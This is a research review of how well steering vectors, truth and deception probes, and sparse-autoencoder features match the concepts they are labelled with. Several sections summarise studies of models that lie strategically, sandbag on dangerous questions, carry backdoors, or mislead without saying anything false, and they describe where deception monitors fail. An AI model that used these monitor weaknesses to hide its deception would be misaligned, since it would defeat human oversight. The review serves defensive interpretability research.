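Conversely, one vector can have several effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. If a direction stood for one concept, applying it more strongly should produce more of that concept. Hewitt's result shows that a vector's effect at one strength need not predict its effect at another. However,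 he deliberately searched for such vectors, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary difference in means behaves this way. In a milder example, some of GLM-5's responses to steering rose and then fell as the strength increased.

An engineer can still use a vector that reliably makes a model less sycophantic on new prompts and does little damage, even if it doesn't represent sycophancy. But the label needs to be right if she wants to explain the model's behaviour or predict what the vector will do in situations she hasn't tested.

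### The best detector is usually not the best steering vector

A natural way to check a label is to see whether the vector also detects the concept. The results in *AXBENCH*, where probes detected concepts well and steered badly, already suggest that this check is weak. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined the gap more closely by testing a whole range of directions between a probe and the difference in means. Each direction is proportional to

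w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how much the activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that favours entries with little variation, and a very large λ gives the difference in means.

Suppose the averages for baseball text and other text differ by (2, 1), and the variances of the two entries are 4 and 0.25. With λ = 0, w is (0.5, 4), because the second entry distinguishes the two kinds of text more reliably. With λ = 1, w is (0.4, 0.8). As λ grows further, its direction approaches that of (2, 1), the difference between the averages.

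The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Like Luo and colleagues, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction in between steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for detection and steering.

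Probes also transferred between models better than steering vectors did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between two models' activations on neutral text and used it to transfer both. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, while difference-in-means vectors kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. Only three pairs gave a clear result by the preset criteria, however.

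Some vectors detect a concept but steer the model away from it when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy found such vectors among the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In Olmo, one vector separated short-sighted answers from others, yet adding it made the model less short-sighted on average, and subtracting it made the model more short-sighted. The reversal applies to the vector's overall effect, not just to its effect on some anti-steerable inputs.

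The researchers looked for the cause in later heads that also detect the concept well. They steered one head and measured how far a later head's activation moved along the later head's own vector, divided by the normal standard deviation along that vector. If the normal standard deviation is 2 and steering lowers the value by 1, the response is −0.5, as if the text contained less of the concept. Responses tended to be positive for ordinary vectors and negative for inverted ones. An engineer can therefore spot a likely inversion and reverse the vector's sign without generating or judging any text.

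Applying this correction to inference-time intervention improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The method steers the heads that best detect a concept, so it is likely to pick up inverted vectors. Some of its failures may therefore have come from steering in the wrong direction rather than from a missing concept.

A direction that detects well may also have no special effect on behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting such models. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the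 trigger.

### Asking the model what the vector means

Researchers can also add a vector to a model's activations and ask the model what it notices. Jack Lindsey tried this in 2025 with 50 concepts. He told models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, added a concept's vector on some trials, and asked whether they detected a thought and what it was about. The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept.

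Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on the open models Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts chosen to cover a wide range of nouns. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses and named the right concept in 14%, compared with 32% and 13% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual false-positive rates could be several per cent.

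The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it.

The researchers attribute the correct answers to the steering itself. A "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", including when someone asks what it has noticed. Correct naming fell sharply when they stopped steering before the model began its answer, which supports this explanation. Having Qwen write the injected word earlier in the conversation, as a hint, also helped naming more than detection, raising the rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and the rate of detection by at most 11. The vectors do carry something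 related to their labels, since they make the word more likely. But the model's answer doesn't independently confirm this, because it is also an effect of the steering.

Models' reports of noticing an injection may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes. In one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, steering also led Qwen to say in 29% of coherent responses that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question about injection, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the result in that setting. At many other layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves.

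Shiller (2026) reran such experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* and described the results as "fairly messy". He concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. Closed models are the most plausible candidates for genuine introspection, but only their developers can test them in this way.

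## Do probes for truth, deception and harm recognise them in new data?

Researchers usually train a probe to tell whether a model is lying, because the model's own account of its activations is weak evidence. Probes detect concepts well when the test data resemble the training data, as they did in *AXBENCH*, but researchers have no labelled collection of the lies they most want to catch. They have to train on falsehoods they can label, such as wrong statements about capital cities, and hope that the probe also works on an AI agent that hides a crime from its employer.

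### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and recorded the model's activations on each. They subtracted the average of each group, to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

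[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also meet this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises such outputs. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS probes trained only on Amazon reviews also transferred well, averaging 71.8% on the other datasets, which included news topics and common-sense questions. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of truth. However, accuracy was lower in GPT-J, at 61.7%, and this was the only model tested of the type behind today's chatbots. CCS sorts answers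 into two groups without showing which group is true. The researchers used whichever labelling of the groups scored better, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of one model's prompt lowered the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the falsehoods. This weakens the evidence that the probe found what the model knew in spite of what it wrote.

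### Other properties satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions baseball, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

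This is a perfect score, although the probe would output "yes" for every question about baseball and "no" for everything else. The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them.

In experiments, training sometimes found features unrelated to the one being tested. Researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. CCS and two standard clustering methods did well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The clustering methods mostly sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did CCS in many runs, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

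A more realistic version added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion emphatically to produce a similarly clear result. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's views in general terms without giving her answer to each question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs still learned to predict her view.

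*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an attempt to repair CCS, explains why subtracting the averages isn't enough. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect what the model knows.

### Negated statements

Labels don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects. Most of the rebuilt probes did quite well at classifying statements on a subject missing from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted "not" into the statements. The ranges below cover three layers of a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters.

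| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Although the wider training included the ordinary version of every test statement and negated statements on the other subject, the probes did little better than guessing.

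CCS failed in another way when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on sentences paired with their negations. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had just learned to detect the negation. It gave sentences without "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and sentences with it at most 0.04.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests a possible explanation for the supervised probes' scores below 50%. The words "Paris" and "France" are closely associated. This association goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France", so a probe that learned to rely on it from the first kind of sentence would tend to get the second kind wrong.

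Suppose the first entry of an activation records truth, and the second records association more strongly:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statement | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated statement | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

On ordinary statements, the difference in means is (2, 4). A true negated statement scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and a false one scores 6, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If the training data contain equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, the second coordinate's association with truth cancels out. The difference in means becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four kinds of statement correctly.

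Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites did help. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements in fixed templates. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Probes for the smallest model transferred less well.

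They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were less probable than false ones, so the truth probes must use something besides plausibility. A causal test was less decisive. They shifted the model's activations on false translations along a probe's direction and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, with 1 meaning that it did so as confidently as for true statements. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction for truth scored 0.85 and the one for likely text scored 0.70. True translations also tended to be likely text, which may explain why the likely-text direction scored so high.

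Marks and Tegmark point out that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to separate "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann had raised the same problem. A probe for "true and easy to verify online" would pass any test made of facts that researchers can label with confidence, but it might fail on the claims where people most need a detector.

### Does a second direction repair the probe?

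*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes that models represent truth along two directions. One is the same for all statements, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. In the example above, the first entry would be the general truth direction and the second would be the one that reverses. The paper's method learns both directions from simple labelled statements, which lets it separate truth from the effect of "not".

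They found the same two-dimensional structure in several models from the Llama and Gemma families. The harder test used 52 scenarios in which Llama 3 8B lies after reading some context. In Bürger's summary of the paper, the new method classifies 95% of replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The conference slides give 93.8% for the new method.

This is a success on data quite unlike the training statements. But when a reader asked whether the direction might be a mixture of other features and fail on, say, French text, Bürger said the team could not rule this out and would need many more tests to be confident.

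Some statements, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example "France is hexagonal", are neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* therefore gives its probes a third category, "neither".

### When the model gives its own answer

The evidence for universal truth directions comes largely from statements that researchers wrote. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) instead tested whether probes can detect a model's own mistakes. They used ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning, and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

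Within a single dataset, probes worked well when applied to the answer token, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral 7B Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. The best baseline that used only the model's output scores reached 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics.

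The team then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat the baseline, which uses the lowest logit among the answer's tokens to estimate how unsure the model is. Since most of the apparent transfer can be matched using the model's outputs alone, it is weak evidence for a general signal of truth. The probes beat the baseline mostly between datasets that require similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different sets of common-sense questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth.

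Their scoring favoured the probes. They reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked 70% of pairs in the wrong order scored 0.7. They also chose the token and layer that worked best for each test dataset. Strict scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of transfer.

This result contradicts Burns and colleagues' claim about a task-agnostic representation more directly than it contradicts Marks and Tegmark, who excluded question answering from their definition of truth. A model could represent the truth or falsehood of simple statements, such as "Denver is in Vietnam", in much the same way and still have no single signal for mistakes in both algebra and film trivia.

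### From falsehood to deception

A model can write something false by mistake, so a deception probe has to pick out the cases in which the model is trying to mislead someone. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether very simple training data are enough to train such a probe.

The researchers took their data from Zou and colleagues. In each pair of prompts, one told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be an honest person and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest one. Both were followed by the same true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth." The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the sentence could still have turned out true or false at every token they used. The training data therefore contained no actual lies. They trained the probe with logistic regression at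 one layer and averaged its scores over all the tokens in a reply.

They then tested it on replies that the model had written itself:

| Test | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Reporting an insider trade to a manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Answering the manager's follow-up question | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
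| Deliberately failing questions on dangerous topics | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

These scores are excellent for such a large change of data. To measure how many deceptive replies the probe would miss in use, the researchers set a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, the probe missed 1% to 5% of the deceptive replies.

The 1% false positive rate applies only to chats unrelated to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that honest replies in the test scenarios often scored above the threshold too. The probe seems to respond partly to situations in which deception would be useful, whether or not the model deceives anyone. It also tracks something like morality. When an employee in one role-play admitted that he had exaggerated his part in a project, the probe gave the reply a higher deception score than nearly all ordinary chats.

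The high recall also depended on the choice of layer. Moving the probe two layers later reduced recall to almost zero on both insider-trading tests, although the probe still separated deceptive from honest replies fairly well.

Results also depended on how closely the training data resembled the test. A probe trained on role-plays did slightly better than the first probe on the insider-trading reports but much worse on the deliberately failed questions. The researchers suggest the first probe had an advantage on those questions because its training data also included explicit instructions to deceive. Another probe used the difference between answering "Yes" and "No" to a question about whether the model was being deceptive. On these tests, it tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones, though Anthropic had used a similar probe successfully on models with hidden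 backdoors.

The deception in these tests was mostly blatant. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe just by reading the transcripts, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes were not yet a robust defence against deception.

### Lies of another kind

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collects honest replies and different types of lie from several open models. According to Anthropic's summary, its main finding is that detectors fail to generalise from one type of lie to another. One possible reason is that researchers often train detectors on lies the model did not write itself. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained their probe on text the model did not write, and it transferred well to four tests, so this can't be the only cause.

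*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the collection to test whether probes trained on one type of lie detect others. For each of four models, the researchers train a separate probe on lies where the model is instructed to deceive and gives a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. They then score the probe on three other types of lie. Only the Llama model has data for all three. Gemma has data for one, and Mistral and Qwen have data for the other two, so differences between the models' scores may come from differences between the types of lie.

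It can also be unclear whether a reply is a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many models trained to lie for research don't demonstrably believe the opposite of what they write. If such a model has come to believe its false answer, a detector that labels the answer honest is correct. This makes detectors' earlier successes and failures on these models hard to interpret.

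The team trained 13 new models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. They tested four detectors: two probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that reads the reasoning. When a prompt asked for the lies, all four tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. This is good evidence that the detectors generalise across models.

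The trained liars were much harder to detect. Median balanced accuracy for the probes and the probability classifier fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Of these three detectors, a probe that reads the activations after a follow-up question about lying held up best. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly because they had selected liars whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

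Probes can also reverse on new data. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a 2026 contest between lie detectors, reports that probes worked fairly well within single scenarios. But each of the five linear probes tested was significantly inverted on at least one dataset unlike its training data, meaning it tended to score honest replies there as more deceptive than lies. Orgad and colleagues' measure would have counted a strong inversion as successful transfer. Without labels for the new data, an engineer can't tell that the probe needs reversing.

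A perfect lie detector would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without writing anything false. For example, a seller asked whether a car has ever broken down might reply that it passed its inspection last month. If that is true, a truth probe would not flag it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors that target particular kinds of deception instead of a single general one.

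### Harmful requests

Developers also use probes to flag harmful requests. Labelled examples of these are easier to collect than examples of deception, but they may differ from harmless requests in ways unrelated to harm. If most of the harmful requests begin "Give me step-by-step instructions" and most of the harmless ones are questions, a probe can score well by distinguishing commands from questions.

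*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious requests fail to generalise for this kind of reason. In one test, a language model rewords instructions, keeping the exact meaning but changing the phrases and sentence structure. A large difference between a probe's scores for the two versions would suggest that it has learned typical phrases instead of detecting harm. Because only the wording changes, a drop in accuracy can't come from a new subject or kind of harm.

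Even ordinary typos can break probes, according to work by David, Fomin and LeVi cited in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a paper that aims to make such probes work on real-world inputs. But in a 2024 study by Bailey and colleagues, cited by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, probes for harmful outputs worked well on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has added probes to the public versions of Gemini. Public use involves much longer texts than most of the tests above, so how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens becomes important. Suppose a probe averages these scores and flags any text with an average above 1. It would flag a harmful passage of 50 tokens that each score 4. If the same passage appeared in a document of 1,000 tokens,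 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.2 and the probe would miss it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw a similar failure in a short reply, where a student's sincere-sounding apology pulled the average for his lie below the threshold.

Using the highest token score instead of the average would catch the passage, but it makes false alarms more likely in long texts. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe wrongly flags about 1% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and 86% of those with 20,000. An engineer therefore has to set the threshold using texts as long as the ones the probe will score.

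## Do dictionary features exist for every concept, and do they fire whenever it appears?

An engineer who has no labelled lies to train a probe on can instead search the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a feature that someone has already named "deception". This approach can fail because the dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or because the feature may not fire on some texts that contain the concept. A larger dictionary helps with the first problem, but some evidence suggests that it makes the second one worse.

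### How many concepts have a feature?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They also checked for missing concepts, which most papers that propose a method don't do.

For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude explained each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

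They then looked at 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods each. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. In each dictionary, the chance of having a feature reached 50% at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

where a live feature is one that fires at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million. A concept therefore had roughly an even chance of a feature if its name came up once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features, or a dictionary of nearly 3 billion if the same share were dead.

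The rule is approximate. The word counts included some false matches, such as "lead" used as a verb. The SAE's training data also resembled the model's own, so the researchers couldn't tell which dataset matters. But *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar failure in image models. An SAE had no feature for birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few of the photographs.

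A concept without its own feature may still be present in the dictionary as a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but this is little help to someone searching the labels for "New York City". The 60% figure is also based on only one prompt per borough, so it doesn't show that a feature fires on most mentions of its borough.

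### Other sizes and other random starts

A larger dictionary differs from a smaller one in more than its extra entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one and called the feature novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were novel compared with a dictionary half the size. Adding novel features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so these features carried information the smaller SAE had missed.

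One of the novel features fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

Larger dictionaries can also lose general features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn one feature for each colour and each shape, six in total, and represent a blue square with two of them. An SAE with nine features can learn one for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours this, but the larger dictionary then has no feature for "blue", only a separate feature for each blue shape. To look for such combinations, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in a large dictionary. It split the "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany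 and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random initialization. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

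Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words. Whether an engineer found the first feature would have depended on the random seed.

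How many features recur depends heavily on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recurred, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. The less stable SAEs were mostly TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each token. The overlap rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries. In the first version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

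These figures compare feature directions, so they don't measure how many concepts two SAEs share. If one SAE has a single "baseball" feature and another has separate features for players, matches and equipment, the "baseball" feature may count as unshared even though both SAEs cover the sport. Researchers would have to test the same list of concepts on each run to measure how much concept coverage varies. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that papers should at least report the agreement between runs as a standard measure.

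### What a feature's name leaves out

When a feature does exist, the evidence for its name usually comes from texts on which it fires. For each of their example features, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that the concept is present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. To test the first claim, they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations per feature. This test doesn't measure how often a feature fails to fire when its concept is present, so a baseball feature that fired on only one baseball report in ten, and on nothing else, would pass perfectly.

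Naming a feature after its strongest activations can also hide false positives. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires most strongly on the bridge, but it fires more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by an outside reader, argues that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge and that such names give a false sense of security.

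In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted both misses and false alarms for individual neurons. Neurons are the units inside a model's feed-forward blocks, and researchers name them in much the same way as SAE features. An earlier project had used GPT-4 to write explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and had scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from those whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence.

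The neurons fired on only 64% of these, so they missed 36% of the instances of their supposed concepts. The "days of the week" neuron fired on a Wednesday but missed a Thursday. Only half of the neurons' activations fitted the explanation. (The paper calls the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because it treats the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. For someone using the neuron to detect the concept, the terms are the other way round.)

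The original scores missed this because each used only ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share q of all texts mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does so is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

If q is one in a thousand, this is about 0.5%. The neuron misses half of the years in its explanation but would usually get a perfect score. Any score that combines strong activations with random text has this weakness, and the weakness is worse for rare concepts.

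### Why a feature for S skips "short"

Some SAE misses have a systematic cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied first letters because it is clear which words begin with S. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly.

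A second feature, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", encodes the missing information that the word starts with S. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the probe for S (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it fires about five times as strongly on this word as the main feature normally does, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction.

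They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty on active features. Suppose the first entry of an activation records "starts with S" and the second records "short". Then "sap" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). In the table, every direction in the dictionary has length 1, both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly, and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty.

| | Separate features | Absorbed |
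|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "S" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" feature | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Penalty on "sap" | λ ("S" at 1) | λ ("S" at 1) |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ (both at 1) | 1.41λ ("short" at 1.41) |

Absorption lowers the penalty by 0.59λ every time "short" appears, or by a full λ if the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths. The encoder can keep the "S" feature from firing on "short" with weights of (1, −1), which give 1 for "sap" and 0 for "short".

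This saving doesn't reduce accuracy, because "short" always starts with S. If the second entry could be active without the first, the merged direction would wrongly add an S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one could occur only with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in the second case.

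Many ordinary concepts are nested in the same way. Every text about the World Series is about baseball, so a "baseball" feature might not fire on those texts if the World Series has its own feature. Similarly, a "deception" feature could fail to fire on a common kind of fraud.

The researchers counted a case as absorption if none of the letter's main features fired, the probe still classified the word correctly, and one other feature, pointing slightly towards the letter, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. The count probably understates the problem, because it leaves out cases in which several features share the letter or the main feature fires too weakly. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved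 the letter to a later token.

First letters may be an unusually bad case, since any common word that starts with S could absorb the letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and adds a graded measure that also counts partial absorption.

### Measuring the misses without a label

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to test thousands of features without naming them. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it fires and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. If a watermelon feature fires on eight of ten new sentences about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.8.

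The low sensitivity was mostly due to the features, not to poor examples written by the language model. To check this, the researchers mixed 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples and with texts written for other features. Annotators who didn't know which were which judged 79% of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

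Most features fired on most of the new texts. In an SAE with 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. It also fell with size in all seven types of SAE that the researchers compared.

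Even these figures are probably too favourable. The researchers excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to fire on their own examples once those were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, including the rare ones that a large dictionary is supposed to add. The new texts also imitate the examples that activated the feature. A "baseball" feature that fires only on newspaper reports would therefore be tested on new newspaper reports, and could score 1 while missing every radio commentary.

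In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disagree with Tian and colleagues about the cause. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. They separately varied the number of features in the dictionary and k, the number kept for each token. For the less common features, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, but hardly changed between dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 features. Tian and colleagues had found that sensitivity fell with the size of the dictionary and rose with the number of active features.

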